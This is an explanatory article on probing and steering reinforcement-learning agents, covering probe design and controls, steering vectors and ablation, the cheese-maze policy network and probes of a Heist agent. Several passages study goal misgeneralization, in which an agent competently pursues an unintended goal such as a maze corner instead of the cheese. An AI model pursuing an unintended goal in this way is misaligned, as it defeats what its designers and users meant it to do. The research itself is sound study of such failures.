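# Probing and steering reinforcement learning policies to find out what agents represent

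## What a probe reads and what steering changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Such agents play chess, solve puzzles and control robots. Most are neural networks, which learn by adjusting a large set of numbers. Reading these numbers does not explain why an agent chose a particular action, so researchers mainly use two other methods. In probing, they train a small classifier to predict some fact, such as where the goal is, from the numbers the network computes as it runs. In steering, they change those computed numbers and see whether the agent behaves differently.

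Much of the method comes from work on language. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors, and spends most of the review on conclusions that such studies drew too quickly. In research on agents, three claims are easy to confuse: that the network contains some information, that the agent uses it, and that it amounts to a goal, a memory or a plan. Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the next.

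### An agent in a corridor

In a hypothetical task, an agent is in a corridor two squares wide that ends in a junction. A lamp at the entrance shines red or green for one step and then goes out. The agent earns a reward of 1 for turning left at the junction if the light was red, or right if it was green. The wrong turn earns nothing, and either turn ends the episode (one complete run of the task).

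At every time step the agent receives an observation (here the squares next to it, and the lamp while it is lit) and takes an action (a step in one of four directions). The policy is the network that maps the observation, and any memory the agent keeps, to a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by reward become more probable. Probing and steering both work on activations, which are the numbers computed inside the network while it processes a particular input. Activations change at every step, while the weights of a trained agent stay fixed.

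Many agents also estimate a value, the reward they can expect from now on. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definition, the expected sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the turn is the fourth action, an agent that always turns the right way has a value of 0.9³, or 0.729, at the entrance. An agent that has forgotten the colour before it reaches the junction has half that value, because it can only guess which way to turn.

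### Where the colour can persist

The lamp is dark when the agent has to turn, so something must carry information about its colour from the entrance to the junction. One candidate is a hidden state, the activations that a recurrent network passes from one time step to the next. The network in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) received only one video game frame at each step, but it still detected the speed of objects on the screen, which a single frame doesn't show.

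A designer can instead store past observations in a buffer and feed them to the network alongside the current one. The 2015 study compared its recurrent network with this approach and found no systematic advantage for either across the games it tried. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do something similar with their context window, which holds the past input they can use at once. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) lists both, along with external stores that an agent retrieves entries from as needed.

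The environment can also carry information about the past. Suppose the agent steps to the left side of the corridor after a red lamp and to the right side after a green one. Every later observation then shows a wall on that side, and a policy with no memory only has to turn towards the wall. *Learning Policies with External Memory* borrows the term stigmergy for this: the agent alters what it will later perceive, so that a memoryless policy performs well. Martin and colleagues formalize the idea. They define an artifact as an observation which guarantees that some different observation came earlier, as a folded page corner guarantees that the reader once saw the page unfolded. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing information about what comes next. In their navigation experiments, an agent with 16 weights per action that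 could see the shortest path marked on the ground earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path.

A feedforward policy that receives one observation at a time has no hidden state or buffer, so it can keep information about the past only in the environment, including the agent's own position. This can be enough for demanding tasks such as timing an interval. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to wait for as long as an interval they had just been shown. The recurrent agent kept a rising and falling count in its hidden state. The feedforward agent moved its gaze along a stereotyped path and used its position on that path to track time. Both agents' activations reflected elapsed time, but only the recurrent agent stored it internally.

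### Training and scoring a probe

To find out whether the activations at the junction contain the lamp's colour, researchers run the trained agent for many episodes, record the activations at each step as a list of numbers h, and attach the true colour as a label. A linear probe then computes a score, the logit, for each possible answer k:

logit k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k holds one weight for each activation, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and b_k is a constant. The probe predicts the answer with the highest logit. Training changes only w_k and b_k, not the agent. When the quantity is continuous, such as a distance, a single weighted sum of the same form predicts it directly.

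Because the recordings cover whole episodes, the labels can describe what happens later in an episode. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One of their labels for each square of the board was the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never". They trained the probes on 3,000 recorded episodes and tested them on 1,000 others, played on a separate set of levels. Testing on held-out episodes helps reveal whether a probe has merely memorised its training examples. Their smallest probes also had little capacity for memorising, with only 160 weights connecting 32 activations to five possible answers.

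Plain accuracy is a poor score for such labels because the agent never enters most squares. If "never" is correct for 90 of every 100 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate but useless. Bush and colleagues therefore report macro F1. The F1 for a label is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the fraction of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and the fraction of squares with that label that the probe identifies. Macro F1 averages these scores equally across the labels. The probe that always predicts "never" has an F1 of 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is 0.19.

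*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) addresses the same problem by scoring a probe as (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority), where majority is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If that guess is right 90% of the time, a probe with 95% accuracy scores 0.5, or half the possible improvement.

### Why a high score can mislead

A probe may succeed because the answer is already in the agent's input. If an agent keeps to the left wall after seeing a red lamp, a probe on its activations will decode the lamp's colour at the junction, but so will a probe given only the picture of the walls. Training the same probe on the agent's raw input, as an observation baseline, reveals this. Bush and colleagues' probes did far better than their baseline, but in one case among the agents trained on the maze game Heist and the survival game Craftax, the baseline matched the probe.

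A probe on the agent's activations can beat the baseline, a linear probe on the raw input, even if the agent has no memory. The network may have computed something from the current observation that a linear probe can't extract from it, such as whether a route to the exit is open. To learn whether the current observation contained the answer, researchers have to train a more powerful model on it, a comparison that Belinkov describes as an upper bound for probing. Where the task allows it, a cleaner test is to compare moments with identical observations but different pasts. For example, researchers could place the corridor agent on the same junction square after a red lamp and after a green one. If a probe can still tell which colour the agent saw, the information came through a hidden state or a buffer. A feedforward policy produces exactly the same activations in both cases, so no probe can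 separate them.

Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from untrained networks with random weights. Recurrent networks are especially prone to this because even an untrained one mixes each new input into its existing hidden state. Deverett and colleagues froze the recurrent part of their timing agent at its random starting weights and trained only the rest, and the agent learned the task as well as before. Anyone who decodes elapsed time from a trained hidden state should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and credit training only with the difference.

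A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, even if the model doesn't represent the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it from a language model's activations. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word has which label. On the real task, identifying parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a probe with an extra nonlinear layer reached 97.3%. On the arbitrary labels, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the nonlinear one 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. This is a good part of the case for linear probes, although their 71.2% on arbitrary labels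 shows that they can memorise too.

Belinkov points out that the design suits properties of single words and is harder to apply elsewhere. An agent's activations come in sequences, where the obvious shortcut for a probe is time. A probe for "the agent will soon reach the goal" can do well by detecting that the episode has been running for a while. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem in language models that reason step by step, using two controls that would carry over to agents. One gives all states at the same position in the sequence the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves how common each answer is there but removes any other link between states and labels. The study's probes beat the shuffled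 control in all 50 cases at the layers it focused on.

### Slow quantities and the easy future

Much of what an agent observes changes slowly, so the past and the future are both easy to decode from the present. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) shows why a model that uses only the current input can appear to capture a rule in which each output copies the previous input. If the input rarely changes, its current and previous values are nearly always the same. Similarly, an agent that moves to another room every 50 steps will be in the same room ten steps from now about 80% of the time, so a probe that decodes only the current room would "predict" the future room at that rate. Evidence of foresight has to come from the other 20% of cases, in which the agent changes rooms within those ten steps.

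Slow change also corrupts the split between training and test data. In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues showed this by recording electrical signals from ten watermelons with EEG equipment. They cut the recordings into segments, labelled the segments as though they came from a standard experiment on emotions, and trained a small network to decode the four labels. Accuracy was 88.7% when samples from each segment appeared in both the training and the test data, but 24.7% when whole segments were held out, where guessing gives 25%. The network had learned to recognise which segment a sample came from, which was enough to give the label because all samples in a segment shared one. Neighbouring steps of an episode resemble each other in the same way, so each episode should go entirely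 into either the training or the test data, as in Allchin's split.

### Steering

Steering means editing an agent's activations while it runs, without retraining it, to change its behaviour in a predicted way. In the simplest edits, someone notices what an activation responds to and sets it by hand to a chosen value. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early case from 2017, in which fixing the value of a single unit in a text-generating network pushed the text towards a chosen sentiment.

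Most work uses a steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from many activations at once. One way to get such a vector is to run the network on two inputs, or two sets of inputs, that differ in the feature of interest, and take the difference between the activations. For the corridor agent, this could be the average hidden state after a red lamp minus the average after a green one. The vector also captures any other difference between the two sets. If the agent walks on a different side of the corridor in each set, for example, the vector will reflect its position relative to the walls as well as the lamp's colour.

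A trained probe supplies a vector too, because its weights w_k already form a direction in the space of activations, and moving h along that direction raises the logit for answer k. Write p for this vector and leave the constant b_k aside. Bush and colleagues used plain addition:

h' = h + p

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked for the smallest edit that lifts the logit to a chosen target a:

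h' = h + p · max(0, a − h·p) / |p|²

The formula gives the smallest change to h that raises the logit, h·p, to at least a. Any change to h has a part parallel to p and a part perpendicular to it. Only the parallel part affects the logit, so the smallest sufficient change is a multiple of p. Adding cp to h raises the logit by c|p|², and setting this equal to the shortfall, a − h·p, gives c. The "max" leaves the activations unchanged if the logit is already at least a.

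Take an example with two activations, h = (1, 2), and p = (3, 4). The logit is 3·1 + 4·2 = 11, and |p|² is 25. Adding p to h gives h' = (4, 6), with a logit of 36. To reach a target of 21, the logit must rise by 10, so c = 10/25 = 0.4 and h' = (2.2, 3.6), whose logit is 6.6 + 14.4 = 21. Addition moves the activations a distance of 5, while the targeted edit moves them a distance of 2.

Addition raises the logit by 25 wherever it starts. A state at −40 ends at −15, probably still too low to matter, and a state at 60 ends at 85. The targeted edit raises the low state to 21 and leaves the high one unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues searched over target values and found that high ones could destabilise the agent and make it act randomly, while low ones had no effect. They report needing this edit, instead of plain addition, to see any effect on difficult Sokoban levels.

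### Checking that the edit did what it seems to do

Almost any large disturbance will change what a network does. A steering test should therefore measure the causal effect, meaning how often an edit changes behaviour in the way the probe or label predicts, and compare it with the effect of a random vector of the same length. In the two-number example, the vector (4, −3) is as long as p and at right angles to it. Adding it gives (5, −1) and leaves the logit at 11. Real networks have far more dimensions, so a random direction is nearly always close to a right angle with p. If random vectors of the same length send the agent left as often as the "left" vector does, the label "left" does not explain that vector's effect.

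Ablation works by removal. Researchers may set some activations to zero, or take out only the component that the probe reads:

h' = h − p · (h·p) / |p|²

In the example, this gives (−0.32, 0.24), with a logit of exactly 0. If the agent then fails at the task, it was probably using the removed component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns against concluding that the component was unused if the agent still succeeds. Behaviour may survive because the network holds the same information in a second place. Removal can also leave traces of the target or damage something else.

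Resampling replaces some activations with those the network computes on another input. Suppose the corridor agent reaches the junction after a green lamp, and researchers replace its hidden state with one from a run with a red lamp. If the agent now turns left, the hidden state carried the colour and the agent used it to choose the turn. Because the inserted values come from a real run, they are less likely than zeros to put the network into a condition it never meets, though a partial swap can still combine values that would not occur together. Researchers can also exchange only the component along p. This is the same as the targeted edit, except that the other run supplies the target and the logit can move down as well as up.

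### Information present and information used

A probe shows that information is present in a form that a simple readout can recover. It is trained separately from the agent, and its training does not depend on how later layers use the activations. Barez and colleagues note that a network may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models on data where a certain property was the same in every example and so did not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the activations. A low probe score does not prove that information is absent, because it may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

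Edits can provide evidence that an agent uses a representation, but this evidence has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that an edit may affect several features at once, or change behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use. A vector that makes the corridor agent turn left could be acting on its record of the lamp or simply on the output for "left". Both are causal influences, but only the first would be evidence about memory. To tell them apart, one would have to apply the vector early in the corridor and see whether the agent still walks straight on and turns only at the junction.

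Allchin's experiments, in which the correct answer is known at every step, show most clearly how much the information a probe can read may differ from what an agent uses. In one task, either a recurrent agent or a random process is chosen at random to add each 0 or 1 to a sequence, and the agent earns its reward only if the sequence ends in 101. The agent sees the symbols but has to track how much of the pattern is complete. A probe read this state from the activations with an accuracy 65 percentage points above the majority baseline. Allchin then edited the activations along the decoded direction in five networks that differed only in their training seed, and checked whether the preferred action changed to the one that the new state called for. It did so in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the network, compared with 4% to 7% for random vectors of equal size. Three of the networks responded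 more to the edit than to a random vector. The other two did not, so for them the evidence shows only that the state was present. Those agents may not have used it, or may have relied on a copy that the edit left unchanged.

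## A maze network and the location of its goal

The first prominent example of steering a trained policy used a network that moves a mouse through mazes in search of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found activations that track the cheese and redirected the mouse by changing one of them. Much of the work had appeared earlier in a forum post of the same title by Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023). The post's authors mention that Hilton and colleagues had already blinded an agent in the game CoinRun to particular objects. Hilton's group searched for its edits by optimisation, whereas the maze team designed theirs by hand.

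### A mouse trained on one corner

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for a study of goal misgeneralization. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses that term for an agent that performs competently on inputs unlike those in its training but pursues an unintended goal. For example, a mouse that takes the shortest route through an unfamiliar maze to a spot with no cheese has kept its skill but is going to the wrong place, unlike a mouse that runs into walls. This is hard to detect from reward during training if the right and wrong places nearly coincide in the training mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Hubinger with the idea, in 2019, of a navigation task in which a location could stand in for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues based their mazes on this idea.

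In training, the cheese appeared at random within the top-right 5×5 corner of each maze, and reaching it earned the reward and ended the episode. In testing, the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes are up to 25 squares on a side and have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks, varying the region where the cheese could appear from a single square to 15×15.

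The network has 3.5 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations whose positions correspond to places in the image. The input is a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze, including the mouse and the cheese. The output is a probability for each of five actions: moving one step in any of four directions, or staying put.

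This network has no hidden state and doesn't need one, because the current picture shows everything relevant to the next move. Anything researchers read from its activations therefore comes only from the current input.

### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues tested how the policy behaves outside its training conditions by running it in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the path to it split from the path to the top-right corner, at a point they call the decision square. In these mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Otherwise, it went to the corner or ended up in neither place.

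They then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of the maze, using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Three distances proved to be stable predictors:

- the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese

With these, the regression was right in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". That is 0.38 of the possible improvement, on the rescaled score that Allchin uses for probes. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the distances was greater. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze, more than chance, determines which one it follows.

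The effect of path length is expected because discounting makes a distant reward worth less. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that maximises discounted reward, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues infer that cheese that is close in the picture attracts the mouse even when the path is long. Their evidence is weak. The two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, and leaving out straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy only to 81.7%. When the team repeated the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three and positive in one, while the other two distances had negative coefficients in all 13. The effect of path length also has experimental support. In two mazes with the same straight-line distances, the mouse was far less likely to go to the cheese when the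 path to it was longer.

The case for more than one goal rests partly on the training task. In the comments under the forum post, a member of the team pointed out that "go to the top-right corner" would not have earned full reward in training. The cheese could be on any free square of a 5×5 area, so the mouse still had to find it after reaching that area. Training therefore favored learning about both the corner and the cheese. A network trained with the cheese always on the same corner square did not need to search for it, and that network learned to go to the square and never left its route for cheese.

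"Several goals" describes the network's behaviour, and a single scoring rule that weighs the three distances would fit the same data. The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first treated the mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions. It later concluded that these cases were part of the pattern and that the network's goals were richer than those two.

Brown and Young have since shown on a larger scale that behaviour outside training can be predictable. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. Each agent was then tested in mazes containing pairs of objects. Brown and Young assumed that each object has a score for a given agent, and that the probability of choosing A over B is σ(score A − score B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any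 number into a probability. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object an agent chose more often in 89.7% of the others. Agents also kept some of their preference for features of the first object after training on the second, even if the second didn't share them. A preference for the corner that persists alongside one for cheese would fit this pattern, although Langosco and colleagues trained in one stage rather than two.

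### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Orderly behaviour doesn't show how a network represents the place it is heading for, so Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 in all. Among the channels that responded to the presence of cheese, Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese in the picture, the positive patch moved with it. They found 11 channels that did this by inspecting them visually.

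Like a successful probe, that finding shows that the location of the cheese is present in the activations. This is expected, because the cheese is visible in the input, and an observation baseline could locate it too. The finding does not show whether the network uses these channels to choose its moves, or whether they carry anything besides the location.

Mini and colleagues used resampling to test whether the 11 channels carry only the location of the cheese. They replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only that location, the replacement should change behaviour when the other maze has its cheese elsewhere, but not when the cheese is in the same place, even if the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place.

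So the network uses the channels, and the location of the cheese accounts for much of their influence. The 11% means that the channels also carry other information, perhaps about nearby walls. The 40% counts any change in the most likely action, including changes that do not lead towards the substituted location, so it is not a causal effect in the strict sense, which requires the change to be the predicted one. In the examples that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse went towards substituted locations near the top-right corner. When the values came from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

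A further test compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random. It measured how much the action probabilities changed, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as it should. But about 70% of their effect remains when the location stays the same, and in the forum post Turner called the numbers a bit weaker than he would have expected. Averaging may partly explain this, because a change that matters at one junction barely changes the mean over a whole maze, most of which is corridor. The team also suspected that the channels it had picked have an unusually large influence on the actions, which would raise both figures in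 the top row.

### Moving the target by hand

If the network uses channel 55 to find the cheese, a false signal in that channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. The channel is a 16×16 grid of activations, each corresponding to a patch of the maze about one and a half squares across. Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 at every step and made no other edits to the network. They had tuned this value by hand on a single maze. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. It sometimes failed to go there, but the unedited policy also sometimes fails to go to the real cheese.

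To measure success, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path from the start to the target and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the right action at each of its t steps:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

They call this the normalised path probability. Taking the t-th root makes long and short paths comparable. If every step has probability 0.8, P is 0.8 whatever the length. For this measurement, they removed the cheese from the mazes so that no real cheese could counteract the edit, and they aimed the edit at every open square in turn. On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels.

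These figures are geometric means over the steps of a path, not success rates, so they can stay high even when one wrong turn is likely to send the mouse to the wrong place. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the mouse takes the right action with probability 0.95 at 19 of them but only 0.01 at one crucial junction. The probability of walking the whole path without a mistake is 0.4%, yet P is 0.76. When a reader of the forum post asked for plainer numbers, a member of the team guessed, without running the statistics, that editing about 11 activations would bring the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

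The edits' success depended heavily on the target square. The further the square was from the path between the start and the top-right corner, the less likely the policy was to reach it, though still more likely than without the edits. The edited policy therefore keeps some of its original tendency to go to squares near that path.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network also tracks cheese outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, since an edit at one layer leaves every other channel as it would be with no cheese at the target. But some of the gap may arise because the edit inserts one large number where real cheese would produce a characteristic patch of values. Resampling all 11 channels from a maze with cheese on the target square, and scoring the result by the same measure, would show how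 much.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team's other edits change the whole layer at once. To make what they call the cheese vector, Mini and colleagues ran the network twice on the same maze, with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without it:

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

They then subtracted v from the activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square, the activations with the cheese minus v are exactly the activations without it, so from that layer on the network computes what it would have computed for the same maze without cheese. At any other square, the mouse's position in the image is different, so subtracting v no longer gives exactly the activations without the cheese, and the result could have been meaningless.

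In 100 mazes, according to the forum post, the median probability of the action leading to the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the probability of heading for the top-right corner rose substantially. As a control, the team added random numbers of similar size to the same activations. The random numbers made the policy partly incoherent, so disturbances of that size don't all produce the cheese vector's effect.

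Adding the vector had almost no effect. This counts against the team's initial idea that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese, because adding more of that motivation should have increased cheese-seeking. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector instead stops the network from detecting cheese at one location in the image. Adding it would then change little, because the network has already detected the cheese that is there.

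If Grietzer's idea is right, a vector from one maze should work in another when the cheese is in the same place, and fail otherwise. The team found this in the mazes it tried, with a tolerance of about two squares. Subtracting the vector often produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, but in at least one maze it clearly did not. Hiding the cheese is therefore a good approximation to subtracting the vector, but the difference between them has not yet been explained.

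### Adding a path to the corner

The same method produced a vector for the corner. Many mazes have no open path to their extreme top-right square, and Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the corner in mazes that have one. Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, therefore copied a maze, opened a corridor to that square in the copy, and subtracted the original's activations from the copy's. The mouse was at the start in both mazes, and the cheese was in the same place.

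Adding this top-right vector while the mouse moved through the original maze made it more likely to go to the corner, even in mazes where it had previously stopped short. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Mini and colleagues had not expected the two edits to combine so cleanly, because training had not prepared the network for either.

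Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the top-right corner. Adding it often had little effect in small mazes, and in one it had none. In another maze, adding half the vector had a weak effect, adding the full vector had a strong effect, and adding five times the vector had little further effect. At 20 times, the mouse became much more likely to go down or left, away from the corner.

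Turner's vector transferred from one large maze to others, though in one of them the mouse seemed to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. This would be expected if the vector were tied to a position in the image, because padding surrounds a small maze and puts its corner nearer the centre of the image.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the policy tracks a priority for reaching the corner and that the vector raises it. The two mazes differ in their walls, so the vector must contain the difference between an open corridor and a closed one. A simpler reading is that adding it may cause the network to respond as though a corridor were there. On this reading, both vectors change what the network registers in the maze (missing cheese, a nonexistent passage) but not its preferences. This would also explain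 why subtraction fails, because taking away a corridor that the maze never had should change nothing. One could test this by building the vector from pairs of mazes that have identical walls in the upper right but differ, for some other reason, in how strongly the mouse heads for the corner.

Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other 14 networks, and it worked in almost all of them. The network trained with cheese only on the corner square had no cheese-seeking for the vector to suppress, and the 2×2 network went for cheese too rarely to give a clear result.

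### A goal or a location

The forum post described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected in the comments that the channel might simply encode where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese should obviously change the agent's information about its location, and that a channel that changes when the cheese moves looks like that information.

One of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. On that definition, a channel that supplies the target is part of the motivation, and editing it redirects the motivation. The team member added that any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that are not themselves motivations, and that each part will look like bookkeeping when examined alone. The team also noted that editing channel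 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 mattered only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore feed a slightly different rule for when to pursue cheese.

The reader accepted that motivation has to reduce to simpler parts, and that false information about the cheese can redirect the mouse. But the reader argued that in an agent that makes complicated plans, no simple rule connects a change in its information to a kind of behaviour. To change what such an agent does across many situations, the reader said, someone would need to find its values, meaning something closer to a utility function. The team largely agreed, and said it was more interested in how learned motivations are built than in redirecting them.

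This dispute is partly about words, but it also affects how strongly the cheese vector supports the team's conjecture that similar vectors could change traits such as how nice a language model's answers are. If the cheese vector works by hiding an object, the support is weak, because a model's niceness is not an object in its input that an edit can hide.

The evidence so far favours the view that channel 55 encodes the cheese's location rather than the mouse's chosen destination. The channel marks the cheese at positions throughout the grid, and the mouse can ignore an edited activation as readily as it ignores distant cheese. If the channel encoded the destination, we would expect edits to it to determine where the mouse goes more often. The network's design also supports the location view. Convolutional layers pass information only a short distance at a time, so an activation halfway through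 the network reflects only part of the image. A choice that depends on the length of a winding path across the maze is probably made in later layers.

Researchers could test directly, without retraining the network, whether channel 55 encodes the cheese's location or the mouse's destination. They could build pairs of mazes with the mouse, the cheese and the nearby walls in the same places, but make the path to the cheese longer in one maze, so that the mouse goes to the corner there and to the cheese in the other. The channel's positive patch should be equally strong in both mazes if it encodes the cheese's location, but should fade or shift when the mouse goes to the corner if it encodes the destination.

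Another reader proposed repeating the cheese subtraction at every layer. At the input, subtraction would erase the cheese from the picture. The reader expected it to keep having that effect in layers that are still decoding the picture, and to stop at the layer where the network starts to plan its moves. The result would be suggestive at best, since subtraction could also stop working because activations in later layers depend more on where the mouse is.

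The clearest test of whether an activation encodes the cheese's location or the mouse's destination would vary whether the cheese is rewarding. Suppose the colour of the walls indicated whether cheese brings a reward or a penalty, and a network learned to approach it in one case and avoid it in the other. Researchers could then set the same activation by hand under both colours. An activation that encodes location should attract the mouse under one colour and repel it under the other, while one that encodes a destination should attract it under both. A related test could use agents that collect several kinds of object, to see whether the same channels mark each object when it is the current goal or each object has its own channels.

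## Agents with several goals in Heist and Craftax

Heist, another game in the Procgen suite that includes the cheese maze, has several kinds of object to collect. The player must steal a gem from behind coloured locks in a maze, and each lock opens only with the key of its colour (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A 2026 summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes a network trained on this game. A level has up to three keys, which the agent must collect in the order blue, green, red before it can reach the gem.

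Like the maze network, the Heist network has no memory and sees the whole maze at every step. The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent holds. The network can therefore work out the next target afresh at every step from the current picture alone.

The network is a smaller version of the one used for the cheese maze, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15. These are followed by fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input and the map-like layout is lost. After about 800 million steps of training on unlimited levels, the agent had mastered the game. In a maze without locks, where it could walk straight to any of the four objects, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

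### Shared channels

To compare the network's responses to the four objects, the Cape Town author ran the agent once through a T-shaped maze. At each step, the author made four versions of the picture that differed only in which object lay at the end of the maze, and averaged each channel over all its positions. The channels that responded to one object also responded to the others, but at different levels. Each channel's four averages, one per object, rose and fell together during the run, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in layer conv4a.

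The correlations are weaker evidence for a shared code than they look. The agent walks the same path in all four versions, so a channel that responds only to the agent's position would produce four nearly identical curves. Only the gap between the curves depends on the object. Each picture contained just one object, so that gap could come from the object's colour as easily as from its role as the target.

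Channels might also respond to several objects because the network has more features than channels and has to mix them. The author checked this with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations in a larger set of units, few of which should be active at once. The autoencoders had four times as many units as the layer had channels, more than enough for each object to have its own. The units still responded to several objects at different levels. The agent performed about as well with the autoencoder's reconstruction as with the original activations. However, an autoencoder under too little pressure to be sparse can preserve performance by copying the channels, so the check is weak if the units weren't sparse enough.

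The author contrasts these results with the dedicated cheese channels in the maze network, and suggests that networks with several goals may represent them differently from networks with one. The comparison can't establish this, because the maze that Mini and colleagues studied contains only one kind of object to collect, so the cheese channels had no second object to respond to. The two networks also differ in depth. And the Heist network does have specialised channels in its first layer, conv1a, where five detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem.

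### Target and direction, layer by layer

The author trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object was the current target and which direction the agent should move in. With four possible answers, guessing is right about 25% of the time.

| Layer | Direction | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
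| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

The author infers that the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) then turn it into movement. The decline in target accuracy after conv3a fits this inference. The direction scores support it less well, because conv3a already reaches 63.6%, close to the peak of 67.3% at fc2.

The first and last rows are probably misleading. A linear probe on all of conv1a can imitate a probe on one channel by giving the other channels a weight of zero. Since single channels there detect particular objects well, a score below chance suggests a problem with fitting the probe. The author attributes the drop at fc3 to compression into action probabilities and a value estimate. But an agent that reliably moves the right way must preserve the direction through to its output, so the low score may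 also be due to the probe or the particular role of fc3.

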